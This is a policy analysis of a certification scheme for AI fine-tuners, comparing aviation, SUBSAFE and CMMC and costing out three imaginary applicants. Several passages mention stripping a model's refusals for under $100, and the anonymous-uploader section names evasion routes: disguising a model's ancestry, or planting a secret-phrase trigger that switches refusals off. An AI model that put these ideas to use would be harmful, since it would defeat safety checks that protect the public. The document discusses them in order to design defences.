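In *First Amendment "Due Process"* (1970), the legal scholar Henry Monaghan argued for a general principle that a judge should hear both sides and decide whether speech is protected, either before the government restricts it or immediately afterwards. Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant's opinions. For fine-tuning, the authority would have to publish its test limits, decide within days or weeks, and justify any refusal in court.

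The American proposals give developers very different procedural protections. Anthropic's draft comes closest to *Freedman* because the government would have to go to court before blocking a model, a requirement that safety advocates dislike. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could get a Commerce Department hearing within 30 days of requesting one, and the government would bear the burden of proof. But except for some constitutional claims, courts could not review the first order until the department had issued a final one. The June directive would be the hardest to defend if a court treated access to a model as speech, because it came in a private letter with no hearing and no published standard.

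The First Amendment restricts only the government, so Microsoft can demand credentials from anyone who wants to fine-tune GPT-5 on its servers, and can refuse a customer for reasons that no federal agency could lawfully use. If Congress required Microsoft to demand a government certificate, a customer who was denied the certificate could bring a First Amendment challenge.

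## A certification scheme for fine-tuners, tried on three applicants

A certification scheme for people who fine-tune AI models has to borrow from other fields, such as aircraft, submarines and medical devices. A recent example is the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which, like a scheme for fine-tuners, has to protect computer files and deal with thousands of small companies.

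The Department of Defense used to accept its contractors' word that they met its 110 security requirements for sensitive unclassified information. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven American security regimes, reports that audits in 2019 found contractors without basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) replaced this system with three levels of assessment. Contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves. Many of those with more sensitive information must hire an outside assessor every three years, and government assessors examine the most sensitive cases. A company without the required status cannot win the contract.

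According to Petronella Tech, a vendor in this market, the official estimate for a small company is $104,670 over three years for an outside assessment and $37,196 for a self-assessment. The Pentagon had planned to make outside assessments compulsory for many contractors on 10 November 2026. In July it suspended the plan and began reviewing the cost to smaller contractors (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*).

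| Regime | What it certifies | Who checks | What forces compliance | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Mechanics, companies, instructions, designs and finished work | Company inspectors, under the regulator's supervision | An aircraft may not fly without a signature | Hard to separate from ordinary maintenance; one approved procedure took about 200 hours longer than a shortcut | New methods escape review; buyers trust forged papers |
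| SUBSAFE | The parts that keep water out, and all work on them | Shipyard quality staff and Navy auditors | The Navy can forbid a submarine to dive | No published total | Complacency; invented test results |
| AI medical devices with a change plan | The device and the procedure for retraining it | The FDA reviews the plan; the manufacturer runs the tests | Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal | Tests and records for every update | A manufacturer could invent results |
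| Hosted fine-tuning | The finished model | The host's software | The host blocks models that fail | Mostly computing, plus honest jobs that fail | Narrow tests; customers leave for open weights |
| CMMC | A contractor's computer security | The contractor, an outside assessor or the government | No certificate, no contract | $104,670 over three years for a small company's outside assessment | Inaccurate self-assessments; too few assessors |
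| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The outside auditors of the largest developers | The Commerce Department | Large fines for developers | Unknown | Few qualified auditors; almost no duties for modifiers |

### What carries over to weights

Records carry over very well. A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. An authority could publish the hash of every approved version, and a buyer's software could check the file against it before running the model. A forged certificate like those from AOG Technics would fail this check.

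Independent inspection should also be easier for models than for machines, because an assessor can test an exact copy while the owner keeps using the original, and several assessors can work at once. The Navy requires new evidence after any work on a certified part. By the same rule, models should be tested again after every further round of training.

Aviation classifies changes as minor or major, but fine-tuning needs a different dividing line. A mechanic can measure a hole in a damaged panel, and a larger hole is generally worse. The amount of fine-tuning data is a less reliable guide, because a few dozen examples may destroy a model's safeguards while a billion words of legal text may leave them largely intact. Whether a change counts as minor or major should therefore depend on what the base model could do without its safeguards and on how its behaviour has changed.

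Other features of the older regimes have no good equivalent for AI models. The Navy supervises four shipyards of its own, whereas people have published hundreds of thousands of modified models. A submarine stays in the yard until someone signs for it, but a thief can copy a model without its owner noticing. And while a pressure test shows whether a valve leaks, no test shows that a frontier model is safe from everyone who might try to misuse it.

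The biggest loss is the rule that an aircraft may not fly without a sign-off, since a private computer will run any file. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests moving the control into hardware, with chips that keep verifiable logs of training runs and limit how much computing anyone can do without logging it. This would come closest to aviation's rule, but Gomes accepts that older chips, the scale of the task and civil liberties are all obstacles. Like the European compute threshold, it would also be poor at detecting the removal of a model's refusals.

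### The proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI

Williams and colleagues, who work at this research institute in Oxford, have made the main existing proposal for regulating modifiers. They compare three routes.

A government that regulated modifiers directly could act against a dangerous modification itself, but it would have to supervise thousands more people and companies, and many of them could not afford to comply.

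It could instead make original developers manage the risk, for example by checking customers' identities, restricting what they can change, or leaving a safety margin in their tests. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. However, many of these measures are impractical for open weights, and a developer might set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent to do.

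The lightest form of regulation is to rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. This requires no new regulator, but a victim may struggle to prove that whoever modified the model was careless and that this caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues do not call for immediate licensing. They recommend starting with guidance and with duties on original developers, then regulating some modifiers if monitoring shows that modified models still cause enough harm. They found verifiable examples of such harm "surprisingly scarce", though they note that it is hard to trace harm to a particular modification. If a government did regulate modifiers, it could decide whom to cover by asking:

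1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, they don't cover the modifier either.
2. Has the modifier significantly altered the safeguards, deliberately or knowingly? If so, the rules apply.
3. If not, does the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the rules also apply.

Other reasons for concern could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in dangerous fields, or heavy use of computing. Williams and colleagues suggest setting the computing threshold at perhaps 10% of the one that brings an original model under the rules, which would be 10²⁴ FLOP based on the EU's threshold for the most capable models. They would consider an exemption if the original developer had shown that its model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

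A modifier covered by the rules would have to register with the authority, stating which model it had modified, how, and for what purpose. It would also have to show that the risk remained acceptable. It could do this by showing that the change does not undermine the original developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Alternatively, it could add precautions, such as new safeguards or running the model only in a restricted environment.

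These questions are much better targeted than the European Commission's compute threshold. Someone who strips a frontier model's refusals for $50 would have to register, while a company that trained a weak model for months would not. But the question about knowingly altering safeguards gives modifiers a reason not to test for changes. A travel company that accidentally damages a model's refusals and never tests for it can truthfully say it didn't know. The rules should therefore require modifiers to test a covered model's safeguards before and after any fine-tuning.

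### Tiered access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers for an earlier step, deciding who may obtain a model at all. Anyone could download models for learning, even anonymously. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download the weights freely.

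A model's tier depends on its capability (C), how independently it acts (A), how serious mistakes would be in its field (D), and its stated use and safety record (S). Each factor gets a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Taking the maximum prevents a developer from hiding a dangerous ability behind low scores elsewhere, but it also mixes up two kinds of danger. A small model that schedules aircraft repairs might score 1 for capability and 3 for its field. That would put it in the top tier, available only to vetted organisations, although nobody could use it to build a weapon. An airline should test such a model thoroughly, but keeping the public from downloading it would achieve nothing.

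The proposal is more useful on weak safeguards. A model whose safeguards have not survived hostile fine-tuning would get the narrowest access its tier allowed, or move up a tier, until its developer supplied better evidence. Since no known safeguard reliably survives such fine-tuning, this would affect almost every capable open-weight model. Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to assign the tiers, but they do not say what scores would separate them. They also acknowledge that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless. Assigning a tier cannot restrict access to a model like Kimi K3, which people have already downloaded.

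### A scheme built from these parts

This sketch combines the two proposals with rules from aviation and the Navy. An authority would publish a list of base models that could help someone cause mass harm if their safeguards were removed. It would rely on hostile fine-tuning tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Fine-tuning a model that was not on the list would need no approval, unless the finished model would be used where its mistakes could injure people. The great majority of hobbyists and companies would never deal with the authority.

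For a listed model, the requirements would depend on who held the weights. If a hosting company held them, it would check the customer's identity, test the model before and after fine-tuning, and keep the results. A modifier that held the weights itself would need an organisational certificate covering its staff, security and customers. An outside assessor would also have to test each major version in which the modifier had altered the safeguards or added dangerous skills.

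A register would list every approved version with its hash, parent model, changes, test results and the name of the person who signed for it. Chae and colleagues have designed a "safety card" that could supply much of the format, covering a model's ancestry, where its safety behaviour came from, and how it behaved in tests. Hosts, model hubs and commercial deployers would have to check the register before running or distributing a modified version of a listed model.

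The three applicants below are imaginary, and so are their costs, apart from the Pentagon's estimates.

### A hospital group with a hosted model

A group of hospitals wants to turn doctors' notes into medication lists. It fine-tunes a listed model on the developer's servers and expects to release four versions a year.

The host confirms that the hospital group exists and that the person placing the order works there. It then runs the safety test before and after each job. The hospital group has to show that the tool is accurate, because the host knows nothing about the group's patients. The group's pharmacists write correct lists for 2,000 notes that the people training the model never see. The group decides in advance to release a version only if it can be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of the tool's lists contain a serious error.

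| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing its own staff, security and records | The Pentagon's estimate for a larger organisation, $48,827 over three years | $16,300 |
| Accuracy test | 2,000 notes, six minutes each, at $80 an hour | $16,000 |
| Safety test | 8,000 answers, of which a person checks 5% for three minutes each | $1,600 |
| Records | 20 hours for each of four versions, at $80 an hour | $6,400 |
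| Total | | $40,300 |

Suppose the first version makes six serious errors in the 2,000 notes, or 0.3%. The upper end of the 95% range for its true error rate is about 0.65%, so it passes. A later version has learned from badly formatted notes and makes errors in 2% of lists. It would make about 40 errors in the test, where the most allowed is 11, so it would almost certainly fail. If the hospital group produces 200,000 lists a year, the later version would have added about 3,400 faulty lists a year. Staff would have noticed some of them, but probably not all.

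Test size also matters, because a version as good as the first would fail by chance about a third of the time with 1,000 notes but about 2% of the time with 2,000.

The hospital group benefits substantially from certification, although most of the benefit comes from testing the product and very little from certifying the people. The scheme would still miss mistakes that appear only when doctors change how they write or when tired staff stop reading the lists. It would also do little to prevent mass harm, but the hospital group adds little of that risk because the host keeps the weights and can close the account.

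### A security company with its own weights

A company with 40 employees and $8 million in yearly revenue downloads Kimi K3. It wants to train the model to find flaws in software and write working attacks, then sell it to companies that want to test their own defences.

The company has deliberately altered the safeguards of a listed model, so it must register. It can't rely on the original safety case, even if the developer, Moonshot, has one and will share it, because the new model is meant to answer questions about attacks. The company must instead show that its own precautions are adequate. It keeps the weights on its own servers, sells access only to customers it has identified, limits each customer to systems they own, and keeps logs.

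An assessor checks the company's security and tries to steal the weights. The assessor also tests whether the model still refuses to help with biological weapons, because a careless engineer could easily have removed every refusal when the job required removing only those about hacking. A customer who wants a copy of the weights also needs a certificate. Williams and colleagues point to a similar EU rule, under which sellers of chemicals that can be made into explosives must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious orders.

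| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of the company | The Pentagon's estimate for a small company, $104,670 over three years | $34,900 |
| Outside tests of the model | Two versions, each taking two specialists 240 hours, at $200 an hour | $192,000 |
| Computing for the tests | $20,000 for each version | $40,000 |
| Compliance manager | Half of one person's time | $90,000 |
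| Customer checks | 200 customers, two hours each, at $80 an hour | $32,000 |
| Total | | $388,900 |

That is about 5% of the company's revenue, which would be painful but bearable, especially if certification led banks and hospitals to buy. A start-up with $700,000 in revenue and 20 customers would pay about $360,000, or half its revenue, and would probably give up.

The scheme makes it harder for criminals to buy or steal the improved model, and it gives investigators logs if a customer misuses it. But criminals can still download Kimi K3 and train it themselves, so the safety benefit depends on how much better the company's version is at attacking software. The certificate prevents very little if the company has only made the model more convenient to use, but keeping the weights secure could matter a great deal if the company has trained it on thousands of private examples of working attacks.

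### An anonymous uploader

Someone downloads a listed model, removes its refusals in an evening for less than $100, and uploads the result to a model hub under a false name. This person never applies for a certificate, so the scheme depends entirely on the hub.

The hub's software detects that the upload descends from a listed model and finds no entry for it in the register. It holds the file back and sends the model 20 requests that the model should refuse. Detecting a small decline in refusals would take many more requests, but 20 are enough to detect their complete removal. Suppose an intact model complies with 5% of such requests and a stripped one with 90%. If the hub blocks any model that complies with more than half, chance will cause it to misjudge either kind of model less than once in 100,000 tests.

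If 500 such uploads arrived each day and each cost an average of $2 to test, the hub would spend $365,000 a year on tests. Paying three people $120,000 a year each to hear appeals would bring the total to $725,000, none of which uploaders would pay.

This would stop many casual users from finding stripped models. One popular "uncensored" model on Hugging Face showed about 1.7 million downloads. If blocking it had prevented 99% of those, 17,000 would have remained. That would meaningfully reduce harassment, fraud and other harms that grow with the number of users, but it would do very little to stop a capable terrorist, who could strip the model privately.

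The uploader could also disguise the model's ancestry, train it to refuse unless the user types a secret phrase, or post it on another site. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban on dangerous open models is still enforceable because most people get them through hubs and cloud companies that American law can reach. He compares the ban to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison is fair for ordinary users, but a model, unlike a gun, can be copied for free. MacCarthy says the main gap is offshore, where American law does not reach.

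The penalties have the same weakness. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day for developers that break the act's transparency or auditing rules. A fine that large would worry the security company, but an anonymous person need not fear it unless somebody can identify them.

### Would it entrench the largest companies?

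Certification tends to favour large companies because its cost barely depends on company size. Lazarus Alliance, another compliance vendor, reproduces the official CMMC estimates, in which an outside assessment costs a larger company $117,768 and a small one $104,670. Spread over the three years a certificate lasts, that is about 1.7% of annual revenue for a small company earning $2 million a year and about 0.002% for a larger one earning $2 billion.

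Small contractors have complained about this. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses about CMMC and that over half supported the suspension.

Critics of AI regulation suspect that the leading developers want this effect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all called for outside testing of frontier models, under bodies modelled on the regulators of aviation, finance and nuclear energy. Their companies already employ the lawyers and security staff that certification requires, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, calls this regulatory capture, or companies using rules to keep out competitors. He predicts a "DMV for AI", after the American offices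 that issue driving licences, with long queues that would help China.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He also reports Amodei's defence that Anthropic favours rules that exempt smaller competitors. Both replies are weaker for fine-tuners than for frontier developers. A restaurant inspection does not cost a small restaurant half its revenue. And exempting small companies would defeat the purpose, because a company of five people can strip a model's safeguards as thoroughly as one of 5,000.

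It would be better to keep the safety requirements the same and change who pays. The authority could charge fees in proportion to revenue, or pay for a start-up's first assessment. It should also bar original developers from deciding who gets a certificate, and require them to give every certified modifier the same safety information, so that they cannot choose their own competitors. The FRONTIER Act has another useful safeguard, a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether the verification organisations remain independent of the AI industry.

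### Research and smaller countries

The scheme could badly slow safety research if it treated every experiment as a product. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment deliberately made models behave badly, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tested 150 fine-tuned versions. At the security company's rate of $116,000 per version for outside tests and computing, 150 versions of a listed model would cost $17.4 million.

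The authority should therefore certify the laboratory and let it make as many versions as it likes, provided it keeps the weights secure and does not put the models to practical use. Only versions the laboratory wanted to release would need tests. Aviation rules similarly let owners of amateur-built aircraft modify them in return for limits on their use. Independent researchers would still be worse off than those at universities, so the authority would need to offer them access to a certified laboratory.

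Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips needed for AI, according to research that Gomes cites. Elsewhere, people often have to choose between adapting an open-weight model on modest local computers and sending their data to a foreign company. If model hubs demanded American or European certificates, a health ministry in a poor country might lose access to the best models for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Rich countries worry about losing access too. Kahn reports that the British government, partly in response to the American export directive in June, is studying what would happen if Britain were cut off from frontier models.

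Most local projects could avoid the scheme by using models not on the list. For the others, the authority could accept certificates from foreign regulators, as the FAA does for repair stations in some countries. It could also pay for some hosted fine-tuning, but that would help only if the host kept offering the service, and OpenAI is already closing its own.

### A shortage of assessors

CMMC ran into this problem before its outside assessments became compulsory. Officials estimated that 76,598 organisations would eventually need an assessment every three years, or about 25,500 a year. In May, when there were only about 100 assessors, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported experts' view that the Pentagon needed thousands. At 25,500 a year, each assessor would have had to finish an assessment every working day. The Pentagon had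 planned to start with 135 in the first year and reach 4,452 in the fourth.

Long waits for approval can make security worse. Mitch and colleagues found that delays in approving cloud services led some federal agencies to use them without approval. They also found that the office enforcing American health privacy rules at one point had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

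AI assessors are even scarcer, because they need to understand both machine learning and either weapons or hacking. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article from the group that devised independent verification organisations, acknowledges that only a few independent laboratories do this work and that the science is not ready for serious oversight.

The number of assessors needed depends mostly on how many modifiers the scheme covers. Suppose 300 organisations hold the weights of listed models and each releases two major versions a year. At 480 hours per version, testing them takes 288,000 hours a year, or the work of 180 specialists who each spend 1,600 hours a year on tests. A workforce of that size seems achievable within a few years. Testing one version of each of the 44,000 models that account for nearly all downloads from Hugging Face would take 13,200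 specialists a full year, and it doesn't seem feasible to assemble that many in the same time. The authority could leave most of these models to automated tests and investigate those with bad results. American nuclear regulators similarly use operators' reports to decide which sites to inspect more closely.

### Moving abroad or underground

Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards foreign providers, informal channels and private computers, where nobody can see what they are doing. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips despite American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their employees used forbidden AI tools.

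These examples show that people evade bans, but not that most would evade a certification requirement. An employee who uses a forbidden chatbot takes little risk and saves an hour. A hospital that secretly ran an unapproved medication tool would risk its licence, its insurance and its patients. Companies with reputations and property to lose will mostly comply if the process is quick and affordable.

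A security company could move to a country with no such scheme and sell from there. The authority could respond as aviation regulators do, by requiring foreign suppliers to meet the same standard before selling in its territory. MacCarthy suggests using access to the American market in this way to make foreign developers, including Chinese ones, comply. This would protect the customers of certified companies, but it would not protect anyone from an attacker who had bought the same model elsewhere.

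### Paper compliance

Self-assessment is cheap, but people tend to give themselves good marks. In August, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors' average scores had reached a record high, but that the contractors themselves doubted them. Under the suspension, the Pentagon relies on these self-assessments and on checks by government staff. In October its task force outlined further steps to reform the programme, according to *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026).

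Outside checks can also miss problems. Mitch and colleagues found that some approved scanning tools in the payment card industry missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security problems still received certificates. Detailed rules can encourage people to complete a checklist and assume they are secure. More flexible rules avoid this but require more judgment from assessors and more expertise from small companies.

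The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to depend less on assessments made at a single moment. A company's security may change slowly enough for a certificate to last three years, but a model can change in an afternoon. An organisation's certificate could still reasonably last three years if each new version of its model had its own tests.

To discourage cheating, the authority should run some tests itself, without warning, using questions that modifiers have never seen. It would not need to repeat many tests. If an independent laboratory had retested 1% of Bradken's batches of submarine steel at random, it would have had about a 91% chance (1 − 0.99²⁴⁰) of picking at least one of the 240 or more with false results. A modifier that releases four versions a year would be harder to catch. If the authority retested one version in ten, it would have a 34% chance of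 retesting at least one of that modifier's versions in a year, and a 72% chance over three years. For models that could help people cause mass harm, it should retest every version.
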